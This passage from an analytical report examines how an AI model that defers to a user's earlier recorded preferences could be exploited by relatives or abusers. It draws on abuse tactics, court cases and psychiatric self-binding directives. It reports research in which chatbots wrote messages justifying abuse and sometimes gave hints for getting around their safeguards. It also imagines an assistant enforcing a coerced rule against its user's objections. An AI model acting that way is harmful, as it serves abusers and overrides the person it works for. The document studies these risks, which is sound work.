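*Moral Change or Noise?* measured how often people answer the same moral question differently. Participants read about two hypothetical kidney patients and chose which of them should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add and the time already spent waiting. Each session had 60 choices. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order so that participants wouldn't recognise them.

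The results cover 404 people who gave valid answers in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. When a choice was repeated, they departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice. They were more consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient than when different features favoured different patients.

People who considered more features were also less consistent, and people who took longer to decide were modestly less consistent. A contradictory record may therefore come from someone who found the question hard and kept weighing it, so it doesn't show that the person was careless or under pressure.

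Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or have worked out what mattered to them. *Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that researchers can't tell which from choices alone, even when they follow the same person over time, and that they would need to know people's reasons. An assistant with only a list of Rosa's past choices would have the same problem.

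These were choices about strangers' kidneys, and people may be steadier about their own savings. Most of the 1,410 people who started the study gave too few valid answers to be included, and they may have been less consistent than those who stayed. Still, as a rough illustration, suppose Rosa's view about her savings never changes, but she has a 6% chance of contradicting it each time the subject comes up. The chance that the record contains at least one contrary remark is then 46% after 10 remarks and 71% after 20. If she has a 20% chance each time, these figures rise to 89% and 99%. This assumes that the remarks are independent, which is probably not quite true.

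The nephew needs only one earlier remark that supports him. Rosa may have told her assistant several times that she would like to live near her friend, and said only once, on the evening after a tiring visit, that she would never leave her own house. He quotes that remark. She did say it, in those words and on that date, so it would pass a check for forgery.

An assistant could protect Rosa from this by following the view she has stated most often. Even at the 20% rate, the chance that more than half of 20 remarks misstate her view is less than one in a thousand. But counting remarks makes the assistant slow to accept a real change of mind. If Rosa states the same view every month for 20 months and then changes her mind for good, her new view won't be in the majority for another 21 months. Giving more weight to recent remarks would shorten the wait, but it would also help whoever had persuaded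 her most recently.

A quotation can also mislead by leaving out the speaker's reason. "My savings are for my care" sounds like an objection to the flat. The full remark might have been "My savings are for my care, because I don't want my daughters to have to look after me", and a home near a friend who can help would serve that purpose well. Carter recommends that people who write medical instructions in advance discuss their reasons, because otherwise it is hard to tell whether those reasons still apply. Knowing Rosa's reasons would help her assistant in the same way, if it reads the whole entry and not just the part her nephew sends.

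## The same tactics in abusive relationships and closed groups

Abusive partners, dishonest relatives and closed groups were getting people to sign, promise or confess things, and then holding them to it, long before AI assistants existed. No documented case involves an AI anchor, but the human cases show which of the four exploits people already use and how far each depends on things an assistant would change, such as fear of whoever enforces the rule.

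### Rules, logs and contracts

*Coercive control* is a sustained pattern of domination that narrows another person's freedom of action. Evan Stark did much to establish the idea. His book *Coercive Control* (2009) draws on court records and interviews to argue that much domestic violence resembles hostage-taking more than a series of separate assaults. The men he studied regulated how their partners dressed, spoke and worked. The tactics he describes include food logs, which make a woman record what she eats and so produce the evidence her partner will use to decide whether she has broken his rules.

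Stark's book was one basis for the UK's offence of controlling or coercive behaviour. Stark and Hester (2018) later reviewed the offence in *Coercive Control*. *Emotional and Psychological Abuse*, a guide for victims from the American legal information service WomensLaw, also lists rules, along with fear, pressure and shame, as ways for an abuser to take over someone's choices.

Sally Challen, the defendant in an English murder case, had moved out of the family home and wanted to go back to her husband, Richard. His conditions included giving up smoking, not interrupting him and not talking to strangers when they went out. He also wanted a post-nuptial agreement that would leave her with less money than she could expect in a divorce. She accepted, and in August 2010 she killed him with a hammer. In 2019 the Court of Appeal quashed her murder conviction because of new psychiatric evidence,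 and prosecutors later accepted a plea of manslaughter. The court accepted that coercive control could be relevant to her defences, though it did not treat it as a defence in itself.

This is the second exploit, a harmful commitment. Richard Challen set the terms when his wife most wanted to come back, and the financial terms would have made leaving again more expensive for her. But he died before anyone tried to enforce the agreement, and enforcing it would only have cost her money. An assistant managing her accounts under the same terms could have refused to pay the deposit on a new flat.

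Abusers also use the other exploits. *Coercive control*, from Australia's eSafety Commissioner, lists "love bombing" as a common tactic. A new partner offers flattery, constant attention and big promises, and later explains his jealousy as a sign of the same love. Anything the victim writes about him in those first weeks will be warm and sincere, so a reference point from that period would favour him.

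Several other tactics create false records. Some abusers run searches on a victim's device and then accuse her of making them, or open social media accounts in her name to discredit her, especially during family court proceedings. Others make her post photographs of the couple looking happy. The photographs are real and come from her own account, so they would pass a check of their source, as would the entry Rosa's nephew typed on her phone.

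The comparison with Rosa is imperfect because she believed in her March rule when she dictated it. According to the eSafety Commissioner, people in abusive relationships often know what is happening and try to manage the abuser to keep themselves safe. A woman who agrees to her partner's rules out of fear may never have wanted them, and she might say so if her assistant asked in a safe moment. Her false preference would then be easier to discover than Rosa's, but only if her partner doesn't read her messages.

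People who mean to protect victims can also end up controlling them. The Washington State Coalition Against Domestic Violence's *Rule-Making and Enforcement, the Violent and Controlling Tactics of Men Who Batter* recommends a well-known article on abusers' rules as important background for any discussion of the rules that shelters impose on residents. The Advocates for Human Rights' *Coercive Control* reports that some domestic violence laws count "psychological violence" as an offence, and that police have arrested victims under these laws. The organisation wants such laws to target coercive and controlling behaviour instead. An assistant that watched for signs of manipulation could also mistake the victim for the abuser if the abuser complained first.

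### Authority granted in trust

A power of attorney lets one person, the attorney, act for another, for example by running their bank accounts. An enduring or lasting power stays in force after the person who granted it loses the capacity to make decisions. People usually grant one for this reason, but it also means the power continues when they can no longer cancel it.

The New York philanthropist Brooke Astor gave her son, Anthony Marshall, power of attorney over her finances, and she later developed Alzheimer's disease. In 2009 a jury convicted Marshall of stealing from her. The most serious count was for giving himself a raise of about $1 million for managing her money. His lawyers invoked both what she had signed and what she had supposedly wanted, arguing that he had acted within his authority and that his mother had wanted to provide for him.

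Official figures on this kind of abuse are patchy. In 2021 the Australian Institute of Family Studies, a government agency, reported on a survey of 7,000 people aged 65 and over living in the community. In the previous year, 2.1% had experienced financial abuse and 14.8% had experienced some form of abuse. The 2.1% includes financial abuse that didn't involve a power of attorney, and the survey left out people who lacked the capacity to take part, who are the most exposed. Denzil Lush, for many years the senior judge of the court that deals with these powers in England and Wales, estimated that financial abuse occurred in 10 to 15% of cases involving the enduring powers of attorney then in use. His estimate may be too high because a judge sees the cases that go wrong, but relatives also hide a good deal of abuse from the courts.

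Even the higher estimate would mean that most attorneys are honest, and without a power of attorney many people with dementia would have nobody to pay their bills. While Rosa has capacity, the law lets her cancel an ordinary power of attorney for any reason or none, but under her March rule the assistant would ignore her objections. The rule is closer to an enduring power of attorney after its maker has lost capacity, except that the attorney then still has a legal duty to act in her interests and a court can remove him. An assistant that enforced the March rule would give Rosa's nephew the attorney's control without either restraint, while Rosa could still object.

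### Scientology's releases

In November 1995, Lisa McPherson, a Scientologist in Florida, took off her clothes in the street after a minor car accident. An ambulance took her to hospital, where fellow Scientologists joined her, and she left with them against medical advice and without psychiatric treatment. She spent 17 days in a church-owned hotel, where other members looked after her. Church staff then drove her to another hospital, where she arrived without vital signs and doctors pronounced her dead. The cause was a blood clot. Prosecutors charged the church's local organisation but dropped the case in 2000, after the medical examiner changed her ruling to accidental death. The church denied responsibility and said McPherson had wanted religious care.

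A later church form, the "Agreement and General Release Regarding Spiritual Assistance", asks members to settle such questions in advance. Signers reject psychiatric treatment and say they expect the church to step in if anyone tries to impose it. They also accept the "Introspection Rundown", a procedure that isolates a person from family, friends and anyone else who might upset them, with church members present around the clock. The form says that nobody can know beforehand how long the isolation will last, and it lets a church official called the case supervisor decide when it ends.

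The church's release form resembles a psychiatric self-binding directive, in which a patient asks doctors to treat her in a future crisis even if she then refuses. In both documents, the signer asks other people to follow her current wishes later, when she may be unable to judge well. But a member who signs the release asks the church to keep doctors away and accepts isolation instead of treatment.

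The church says, including in the form itself, that its opposition to psychiatry is a religious belief. Many signers no doubt share that belief. Adults can generally refuse medical treatment on religious grounds, and a refusal isn't suspect just because a church drafted the wording. The terms on isolation are more worrying because, unlike Ulysses' order to his crew, they set no clear end point, and the person who decides when the isolation ends works for the organisation that the signer might by then want to leave.

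Scientology has also used agreements that members signed against them in court after they left. In *Bixler v. Superior Court* (2022), several former members alleged that the church had harassed them after some of them reported another Scientologist to the police for rape. The church denied it and pointed to agreements the former members had signed while they belonged, which required any dispute to go to arbitration before other Scientologists. A California appeal court refused to enforce the agreements. It held that people have a constitutional right to leave a religion, and that the agreements did not cover harm the former members said the church had done to them after they left.

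A federal appeals court had reached the opposite result a few months earlier in *Garcia v. Church of Scientology Flag Service Organization* (2021). Luis and Rocio Garcia, who had also left, argued that Scientologists could not fairly judge their claim for a refund. The court held them to the arbitration they had agreed to, partly because it did not think judges should rule on whether a religious tribunal was biased. The two disputes differed, since the Garcias were suing over payments they had made as members, but in both the church relied on what people had signed as believers to limit what they could do after changing their minds.

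In these cases, someone makes a harmful commitment and another party later invokes it. The church had to ask a judge to enforce the agreement, and the judge could hear why the signers had left and refuse. An assistant anchored to a user's earlier preferences could enforce a commitment at once, and the user might not have the money or energy to challenge it elsewhere.

### NXIVM's collateral

NXIVM was a company near Albany, New York, that sold self-improvement courses. Its founder, Keith Raniere, also headed a secret group of women called DOS, in which "masters" recruited "slaves" who promised to obey them. In 2019 a federal jury convicted Raniere of sex trafficking, forced labour conspiracy and other crimes, and a judge later sentenced him to 120 years in prison. Evidence at his trial described in detail how the group got commitments from its members and used them.

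A recruit had to hand over "collateral", such as a naked photograph or a damaging statement about her family, just to hear about the group. She had to give more to join, and had to keep adding to it as a member. Many recruits did not know that Raniere was in charge, because their masters described DOS as a group run by women for women. After joining, they feared that someone would release the collateral if they disobeyed, talked about the group or left.

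DOS presented collateral as a way for a woman to prove her commitment. The savers in John's Philippine study also put something at risk to make themselves keep a promise, and some people find that useful. But those savers chose a fixed penalty, knew how large it was, and forfeited the money to charity. DOS kept increasing what the women stood to lose by leaving, and the man who benefited from their obedience also controlled the people who held their collateral.

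DOS began with a small request and then asked for more, as Rosa's nephew might extend his rule. It also recruited women who had trusted NXIVM for years before anyone asked them for collateral. That resembles the first exploit, since the organisation that gained from their willingness to join had helped create it.

Members also had Raniere's initials branded near the hip, often after being told that the design stood for the elements. Prosecutors played the jury a recording in which he planned for each woman to ask for the brand and call it an honour before anyone held her down, so that it would not look like coercion. A recording of the branding could therefore show a woman clearly asking for it in her own voice, even though other people had decided she should. A check for forgery would find nothing wrong. To discover the problem, an assistant would have to know about the conversation in which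 Raniere planned what she would say.

In a 2017 public statement, Raniere said that the women's group was not part of NXIVM and that independent investigators had found no coercion. At his trial, his lawyers argued that the women had joined willingly and that nobody had released the collateral. Even if that is true, fear of its release could still have made the women obey, which would have left no reason to release it.

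Collateral held people through fear, so a member who wanted to leave knew what she wanted and what was stopping her. An assistant that treated her first promise as authoritative would not need a threat. It would decline to help her leave, and it might tell her that staying was what she really wanted.

### Partners who use chatbots

There is still little research on how abusers use chatbots. For *Invisible No More*, McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 on chatbots and violence against women and girls, half of them about a single companion app, Replika. Most of what is known about abusive partners' use of chatbots comes from journalism, first-person accounts and laboratory tests.

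In September 2025, Harrison Dupré reported in *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages* on interviews with more than a dozen people who said chatbots had played a key part in the end of their relationships. One man and his wife had nearly separated in 2023, then made up and had what he thought were two good years. When she began discussing the marriage with ChatGPT at length, quarrels they had settled long ago came back. He said ChatGPT only gave her back what she put in. Another woman, in the car with her wife and their two small children, asked ChatGPT to judge her wife aloud. It criticised the wife for "avoidance through boundaries" because she had asked not to argue in front of the children.

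The first story partly resembles invocation, because an old complaint regained its force even though the couple had moved on. The second shows how easily one person can supply all the evidence and then present the answer as an outside opinion. Rosa's nephew tries the same thing when he sends her assistant his account of her friend.

These are mostly one side's accounts of bitter divorces, and they don't establish that anyone used AI to abuse a partner. Harrison Dupré acknowledges that some of the relationships may have been bad and that the chatbot may have given sound advice. Several interviewees said that their spouses had accused them of abuse after long conversations with ChatGPT, and they denied the accusations. It can be hard for an outsider to tell whether a woman has finally recognised abuse or been persuaded to see it where there was none. OpenAI told the reporter that it was working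 with experts on how ChatGPT responds in sensitive moments. The company had already said that the chatbot should help people think through whether to leave a partner rather than decide for them.

A survivor who writes as jessmaeve describes a more deliberate use. In *Chapter One*, she says it began when her partner used AI for what he called "analysis", and that transcripts and prompts then hardened his suspicion into "a script of control". *Chapter Five*, a later instalment, adds customised chatbots and surveillance, and says that AI did not cause the abuse but became part of its infrastructure. This is one person's account, without her partner's side. If it is accurate, he had a store of her past words and a machine that interpreted them as he wished, which are the two things needed to exploit a record of someone's preferences. But the system worked for him, so he did not have to deceive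 an assistant that was trying to protect her.

Laboratory tests suggest that current safeguards would not reliably prevent this. Kim (2026), in *Anticipating and Responding to Emerging Forms of Technology-facilitated Gender-Based Violence*, summarises an experiment on "AI-facilitated coercive control" from CHI 2026, a leading conference on how people use computers. The researchers wrote four scenarios in which an abuser uses generative AI, including creating material to make a victim doubt her own memory and biasing an AI's answers, and tested them on commercial products. *AI Safety Interfaces for Domestic Violence Support* identifies these as ChatGPT and Gemini and reports that they refused blunt requests but complied with less direct ones. According to Kim, their responses sometimes even included hints for getting past the safeguards.

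The scenario about biased answers most closely resembles tampering with a preference record, since in both cases the victim relies on a system that someone else has secretly influenced. However, the scenarios were speculative. The experiment shows what the products would do for an abuser, but it did not measure how many abusers make such requests.

### Asking an AI to justify control or to accept it

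Two related studies tested what AI systems write when a relationship is already controlling. The first, *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026), asked six systems to write short messages in which an abuser justifies tracking, threatening or harassing a woman, or abusing intimate images of her. Each system received 1,600 such requests in December 2025. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most of them. The other four, from Mistral, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, each refused fewer than 1%.

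A quarter of the requests, 400 per system, said that the woman had explicitly withdrawn her consent. Each of the four lenient systems refused fewer than 16 requests in total, so each must have written at least 96% of the messages that justified carrying on after she had said no, though sometimes with a warning. An abuser can therefore get help wording the argument that her earlier agreement still counts. Newer versions of these systems may behave differently.

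Lyu and colleagues also gave each system 300 pairs of requests that differed only in whether the victim was the man's partner or someone he hardly knew. The two stricter systems complied 4.4 and 10.8 times as often when she was his partner. These ratios don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose many requests of a kind that the systems had already failed to refuse. The results still suggest that the systems treat the same behaviour more leniently inside a relationship, where an abuser is most likely to have earlier promises to quote.

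In the second study, *Same violence, different answer*, Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) wrote a request from the victim's point of view. A woman's boyfriend wants to see her location at all times. She refused at first, he was hurt, and now she thinks he has a point. She asks for help with a letter that apologises, takes all the blame and promises to do what he says. The researchers varied his reasons and his distress, translated the message into nine languages, and collected 3,528 replies from seven systems.

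GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to write the letter every time. The other five systems declined outright in 70% of cases in English but only 20% in Chinese, and the gap was largest for DeepSeek, at 84% and 2%. The boyfriend's excuse also mattered in some languages. In Hindi, 83% of the five systems' replies called the tracking a form of control when he said he wanted to keep her safe, compared with 40% when he said an ex had cheated on him. No excuse made a reliable difference in English. Refusals rose from 48% to 56% when the message described him as very distressed.

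This is the closest published research comes to an AI system helping with a coerced commitment. The letter resembles Rosa's March rule because the woman asks for it herself, sounds sincere and gives up a freedom to the person who wanted her to. But the study ended with the reply, and no system stored the promise or held her to it. If an anchored assistant saved the promise as her settled wish, it might later use her own apology as the reason to refuse her request to turn off location sharing.

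Refusing to write the letter may not always be right. A woman who knows her partner well may want it to calm him down until she can get out, and a refusal could make her less safe. Chang and colleagues reply that the best answers also affirmed her right to decide, and so widened her choices. But their message was scripted, each exchange lasted one turn, and they did not formally consult survivors, so the study cannot show which reply would have served such a woman best. The case against later treating the letter as a preference to defer to is much stronger, because either he pressed her into meaning it or she wrote it to placate him and it was never her preference.

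## How law and medicine test an earlier wish against a later one

Judges and doctors often have to act on something a person said or signed earlier, even though she now disagrees with it or can no longer speak. They ask whether the wish was her own when she expressed it and, if so, whether it still applies.

### A refusal after time alone with her mother

The Court of Appeal case *Re T* (1992) concerned Miss T, an English woman of about 20 who had refused a blood transfusion and was now unconscious on a ventilator. Her mother was a devout Jehovah's Witness, and Witnesses believe it is wrong to accept blood. Miss T had never joined the faith, and a month or two earlier she had told her father that she wasn't a Witness.

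Miss T was 34 weeks pregnant when she went into hospital with severe pneumonia, and she was taking a narcotic painkiller. On the Sunday afternoon, her mother was alone with her for a while. Miss T then told a nurse that she didn't want a transfusion, although nobody had suggested one. That night her mother was alone with her again, in an ambulance to the maternity unit. Soon after they arrived, Miss T repeated her refusal and signed a form that nobody had explained to her.

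*Undue influence* is the legal term for pressure or dominance that makes a decision no longer the person's own. The trial judge found that Miss T had decided under her mother's influence, but that the influence wasn't undue because it hadn't destroyed her will. He still let the doctors give her blood, based on what her refusal covered. The appeal judges also allowed it, but two of the three saw "abundant evidence" that her mother's influence had made the refusal invalid.

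Lord Donaldson, the senior judge, accepted that relatives may try hard to persuade a patient, provided she still makes up her own mind. He asked whether the patient means what she says, or is saying it for a quiet life, to satisfy someone else, or because the persuasion has left her unable to think for herself. People who are tired, in pain or depressed give in more easily, and a parent or spouse can be especially hard to resist. Lord Justice Staughton pointed out that every decision results from some influence. The most precise test he could suggest was whether outside influence had led the patient away from her own wishes to an extent the law regards as undue.

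The evidence was circumstantial. Both refusals came just after Miss T had been alone with her mother, who was a party to the case but never told the court what they had talked about. But Miss T told the nurse that she still held some of the Witnesses' beliefs, and her mother's visit may simply have reminded her of them. The trial judge, who had heard the other witnesses, thought the decision was voluntary. Even with a detailed timeline, experienced judges disagreed about whether the influence was undue.

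### What independent advice could not cure

Lawyers usually guard against undue influence by having the person take independent advice. In *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), a High Court of Australia case, a woman took such advice twice and ignored it both times. Ms Thorne, who was 36 and had almost no money, had moved to Australia to marry Mr Kennedy, a 67-year-old property developer worth at least $18 million. About 11 days before the wedding, he told her it would not go ahead unless she signed an agreement. By then her parents and sister had flown in from Eastern Europe and her dress was ready.

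Under the agreement, Ms Thorne would get nothing if the couple separated within three years. If they separated later without having children, she would get a single payment of $50,000, adjusted for inflation. An independent solicitor who specialised in family law told her not to sign, and Ms Thorne understood the solicitor to mean that it was the worst agreement she had ever seen. Ms Thorne signed it four days before the wedding. In November, about six weeks later, she signed a nearly identical replacement against the same solicitor's advice.

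All seven High Court judges agreed that the courts should set both agreements aside for unconscionable conduct, which roughly means taking unfair advantage of someone in a seriously weak position. Five of them also found undue influence.

In *Reconsidering Independent Advice*, Maher and Puttick (2020) distinguish two purposes of advice. It can make sure that a person understands a deal, or free her from the influence that is making her accept it. Ms Thorne's solicitor achieved the first but couldn't change what would happen if Ms Thorne refused. The trial judge found that without the marriage, Ms Thorne would have had no job, visa, home or community in Australia. The solicitor saw this too, and wrote that she feared Ms Thorne was signing only to save the wedding.

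The judges treated the ignored advice as a sign of influence when considered together with her dependence on Mr Kennedy, his ultimatum and the terms. But an adult may knowingly accept poor terms for the sake of a marriage she wants. Maher and Puttick report the concern that the decision could infantilise people by treating them as unable to decide even after advice. They also describe a perverse incentive. If strong advice against a deal later counts as evidence of pressure, someone who receives it may sign more readily, expecting to escape the deal afterwards.

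When she signed the second time, the wedding was over and she had had weeks to think, but the trial judge found that only the time pressure had changed. Mr Kennedy rang during her appointment with the solicitor to ask how much longer she would be. Her second signature was therefore weak evidence that the agreement was her own choice. If Rosa's nephew still lived with her, her repeating the March rule in April would be similarly weak evidence that the rule was her own idea.

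### What the earlier wish was meant to cover

The trial judge in Miss T's case thought her refusal of blood was her own decision but didn't apply to the emergency. She had asked a doctor whether he could use something else instead, "like sugar solutions". He told her that there were other solutions, though they carried oxygen less well, and that patients rarely needed blood after a Caesarean. Nobody told her that she might die without it. Her father testified that she would accept blood rather than die, and the judge concluded that she had never decided to refuse it if she would die without it.

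The Court of Appeal turned this into guidance for doctors. A refusal covers only the situations the patient meant it to cover, and it fails if she based it on an assumption that turns out to be false. Doctors who think she would change her mind if she could speak still may not override it. Lord Donaldson contrasted Miss T with a Canadian Witness who carried a card refusing blood in any circumstances. A doctor gave the Canadian woman blood to save her life, and a court awarded her $20,000.

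### When the person's beliefs have changed

*HE v A Hospital NHS Trust*, an English High Court case from 2003, concerned a young woman who had signed a document refusing blood as a Jehovah's Witness. She had since stopped going to Witness meetings, become engaged to a Muslim man, and promised to return to Islam, the faith of her early childhood. When she became too ill to speak for herself, her father asked the court to allow a transfusion. Mr Justice Munby agreed. Her refusal had rested entirely on her faith, so it stopped applying when she decided to leave that faith, even though she had never cancelled the document.

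He also ruled that a patient can always revoke an advance refusal, by speech or conduct, while she has the capacity to do so. Any clause that makes the refusal irrevocable or requires her to cancel it in writing is void. If there is real doubt about whether a refusal still stands, whoever relies on it has to prove that it does. On this reasoning, the clause in Rosa's March rule that requires the assistant to ignore her objections would have no effect.

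Much of the evidence about the woman's new life came from her father, who wanted her to have the transfusion. A relative could exaggerate a change of belief, but her father described events that other people could confirm or deny, such as an engagement and missed meetings. Rosa's nephew offers only his opinion that she isn't thinking clearly.

Section 25 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 now sets out similar rules for England and Wales. An advance refusal of treatment is invalid if the person withdrew it while she had capacity, or did anything else "clearly inconsistent" with it remaining her fixed decision. It doesn't apply while she can still decide for herself, or if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances she didn't anticipate now exist and would have affected her decision. Doctors therefore have to consider both what she meant and what she would have decided at the time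 had she foreseen those circumstances.

The section also invalidates a refusal if the person later signs a lasting power of attorney that gives someone else authority over the same treatment. This lets her have someone she trusts decide in place of her old instruction, but it would also help a manipulator who won her trust after she wrote the refusal. The Act guards against this by requiring an independent person to certify that nobody put undue pressure on her to sign the power of attorney.

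### When someone else relied on the promise

A refusal of treatment mainly concerns the patient, but a promise can shape another person's plans. *Binding Future Selves* (Matsumura, 2014) discusses a Massachusetts couple who froze embryos during fertility treatment. The clinic's forms asked what should happen to the embryos if the couple separated, and the wife wrote that she should have them for implantation. Her husband signed the first form after she had filled it in, and later ones while they were still blank. When they divorced, she wanted to use the remaining embryos and he objected.

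In 2000 the state's highest court sided with him. The judges found no binding agreement and said they wouldn't have enforced even a clear one that forced someone to become a parent against his will. Two years earlier, New York's highest court had enforced a couple's form.

Matsumura objects that the Massachusetts judges gave no good reason to treat the husband's later wish as more truly his. Both wishes concerned whether to become a father, and the judges disappointed a woman who had relied on the earlier one when they followed the later. This is a strong objection to any rule that a person's latest wish always prevails. It is weaker for Rosa's instructions about her own savings, because the nephew had no claim to the money and gave up nothing in return for her promise.

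### When the person cannot object at the time

Someone who is unconscious or has advanced dementia can't withdraw earlier consent in the usual way. In *R v J.A.* (2011), a woman had agreed to let her partner choke her until she passed out, and he then performed a sexual act on her. The Supreme Court of Canada held, by six to three, that she couldn't have consented to that act in advance, because Canadian criminal law requires a person to be conscious throughout sexual activity so that she can withdraw her consent at any moment.

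The majority also worried about exploitation, because an unconscious woman can't know whether her partner has kept to what she agreed to. The dissenting judges replied that the ruling took away a choice that a competent adult had freely made about her own sexual life. Their objection is serious, but the partner may still be the only witness to whether he respected her limits.

The Dutch Supreme Court let an earlier wish prevail in April 2020. A woman with Alzheimer's disease had written that she wanted euthanasia if she ever had to live in a nursing home for people with dementia. A later version of her request said she wanted it when she herself thought the time was right. By 2016 she was in a nursing home and could no longer make the decision. When asked about dying, she sometimes said she wanted to and sometimes said it was too soon. A doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling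 her. During the procedure she tried to get up, and her family held her while the doctor finished.

A trial court acquitted the doctor of murder, and the Supreme Court left the acquittal in place. Dutch law allows a doctor to act on a written request from a patient who can no longer express her will, though no doctor has to. The judges held that the doctor could use what else she knew about the patient's intentions to interpret the request, and did not have to follow its literal wording.

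Of the rulings in these cases, this one came closest to Dworkin's view that doctors should follow Margo's document. But it depended on findings that the woman could no longer form a view on the question and that her suffering was unbearable, so it doesn't support overruling a competent person such as Rosa. The woman's second version also shows how much such a document can leave to its interpreter, because by the time anyone used it she could no longer judge when the time was right.

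Outside scrutiny may help explain why the Canadian and Dutch results seem so far apart, though the judges also applied different laws to very different acts. The Canadian partner acted in private and for his own benefit. The Dutch doctor had to consult independent colleagues beforehand and report the death to a review committee. The committee criticised her conduct, and prosecutors then brought the case.

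### Psychiatric directives that patients cannot cancel in a crisis

Some psychiatric patients want a self-binding directive so that doctors can overrule them in a crisis. According to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023), the Netherlands has specific laws for these directives, but Germany, England and Wales do not.

A Dutch patient must be at least 16 and must write the directive with the professional treating her. An independent physician must assess whether she has the mental capacity to make it. The directive must describe the circumstances that call for compulsory treatment, the treatment she wants, its maximum duration, and the conditions under which it must stop. Rosa's March rule had no independent assessment and no end date.

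Doctors also need legal authorisation before they can use the directive. Getting it can take over four weeks, although a crisis may develop in days. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023), Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed a nurse practitioner whose patient should have had authorisation within three days but didn't get it. They favour a faster procedure, in which the patient's psychiatrist and a person she trusts apply together, and a judge hears her and decides within 24 hours.

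Some philosophers would let doctors act on a directive while the patient is still legally competent. In *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, Standing and Lawlor (2019) focus on "spiralling", when warning signs have appeared but the patient can still pass a capacity test. They argue that competence comes in degrees, so she may be competent both times and still have judged better when she wrote the directive. They compare treating her to stopping a man at a damaged bridge until someone can find out whether he knows about the damage. The restriction would be temporary, and she could cancel the directive after recovering.

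Their argument is strongest for someone who has relapsed before and knows how it starts. They also suggest that having a directive could be a reason to demand more competence than usual before accepting her refusal. That would be risky if someone else had shaped the directive, because his influence over it would also make it harder for her to reject it.

### What patients, relatives and professionals think

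The largest study of patients' views, the British paper *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021), analysed a survey of 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. The idea of a self-binding statement appealed to 719 of them (77%). Of the 565 people who gave usable written reasons, 82% were in favour, 7% ambivalent and 12% opposed. Among the supporters, 89% explained that illness distorts their thinking.

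These figures probably overstate support. The survey went to more than 20,000 people on a charity's mailing list, and fewer than 6% completed it or the version for carers. The question also began with the claim that some people think such statements are a good idea. But many of the 565 knew what they were agreeing to, since 62% had been in hospital for their mental health and about a third had been compulsorily detained.

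Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 26 thought what they want while ill can still be valid. One described enjoying mania and getting important things done during it, and expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment anyway. Such a person might sign a directive that reflected the psychiatrist's view of mania more than her own.

The other two studies were small sets of interviews, useful for the range of views but not for how common they are:

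| Study | Participants | Experience with binding directives |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2020–21 | 6 patients, 6 relatives, 5 professionals and 5 researchers | None, because German law doesn't provide for them |
| Netherlands, 2020–21 | 7 patients, 13 professionals and 1 policy expert | All had one, or worked with them |

Participants in both mostly favoured the directives. The Dutch researchers had recruited people who already used them, so their approval is unsurprising.

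Scholars had long worried that relatives or doctors might unduly influence a patient while she writes her directive. Scholten and colleagues compared research from the three countries and found that patients, relatives and professionals shared this worry. In the British survey, only four of the 565 people raised it. One asked how anyone would know that the patient hadn't been befriended "for financial gain". Another, who opposed the directives, described a very controlling family. The low number may mean that the danger is rare, or that people answering an open question about their illness didn't think of it.

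A Dutch psychologist told van Melle and colleagues about a woman with an intellectual disability whose partner did not have one. The psychologist thought the partner and the professionals should check each other's influence on her directive. This could work if they have different interests, but it gives little protection if the professionals see the partner as the helpful one and defer to him.

Relatives can also misuse a directive after the patient has written it. A German professional interviewed for *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) feared that a relative would produce the document during a family quarrel and announce that the time had come to use it. Rosa's nephew used the same tactic, invocation, over the flat. To reduce the risk of a wrong decision, participants wanted a second, independent psychiatrist to assess the patient's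 capacity.

But relatives are sometimes right when professionals aren't. One Dutch patient recalled that her sister had rung to say that the patient was getting ill. The staff had seen the patient the day before and thought nothing was wrong, but within weeks it was clear that her sister was right. A rule that ignored relatives would have protected this patient from interference, but it would also have left her without help.

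Few participants shared the philosophers' doubt that the person who signs a directive is the same person who later refuses treatment. Some British respondents said they become "a different person" when ill, but they gave this as a reason to follow the directive. They regarded the well self as the true one and expected it to return. Parfit's young Russian, by contrast, feared a permanent change. Participants worried more that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the document, which is closer to Rosa's situation.

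### Why the law rarely enforces promises to oneself

Outside psychiatry, people have few legal ways to bind themselves for their own good. The economist Thomas Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, gave the example of someone who checks into a weight-loss camp and asks the staff not to let him leave. If he later demands to go, American law requires the staff to let him, and he can't sue them for it.

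Schelling's explanation is that a legally binding promise needs an addressee. If a man promises only himself that he will stop smoking, he can release himself whenever he wants a cigarette. Usually, nobody else has a reason to enforce such a promise either. A lender will chase a borrower who doesn't pay, but no one gains by checking whether a man did his push-ups before breakfast. Someone who wants discipline can join the army, because the army has its own interest in keeping him.

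An assistant could remove this practical obstacle, since it could monitor a promise every day without needing anything in return. But Schelling also listed dangers in enforcing such promises. The wrong self might act first and use the law to protect a bad habit. A person may also learn something that removes the reason for the promise, as when a man who has sworn off tobacco finds out that he is dying and may as well smoke.

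The objection that appealed to him most was that people may be coerced into "voluntary" restrictions. Once people can make binding promises, employers, judges and spouses can demand them. He imagined letting couples give up the right to divorce when they applied for a marriage licence, and asked who could believe that anyone had chosen this freely. Ms Thorne signed her agreements under similar pressure.

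Schelling still favoured cautious experiments with having the law enforce these promises, and thought it might take generations to find a reasonable approach. In one arrangement he considered, a person could have others lock him up until he had gone 30 days without smoking. If he screamed to get out, someone would have to check what he was screaming about before ignoring him, a step that Rosa's March rule leaves out.

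Lawmakers already use delay to guard against rash decisions, such as by requiring a waiting period or a second reading of a bill. As Schelling noted, this works against an impulse that lasts long enough to act on but fades before the wait ends. But a nephew who sees Rosa every day can keep pressuring her until the wait is over.

### What judges and doctors can check

In three of the court cases, the judges relied on facts that the signed documents left out:

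| Case | What the documents showed | What the judges also learned |
|---|---|---|
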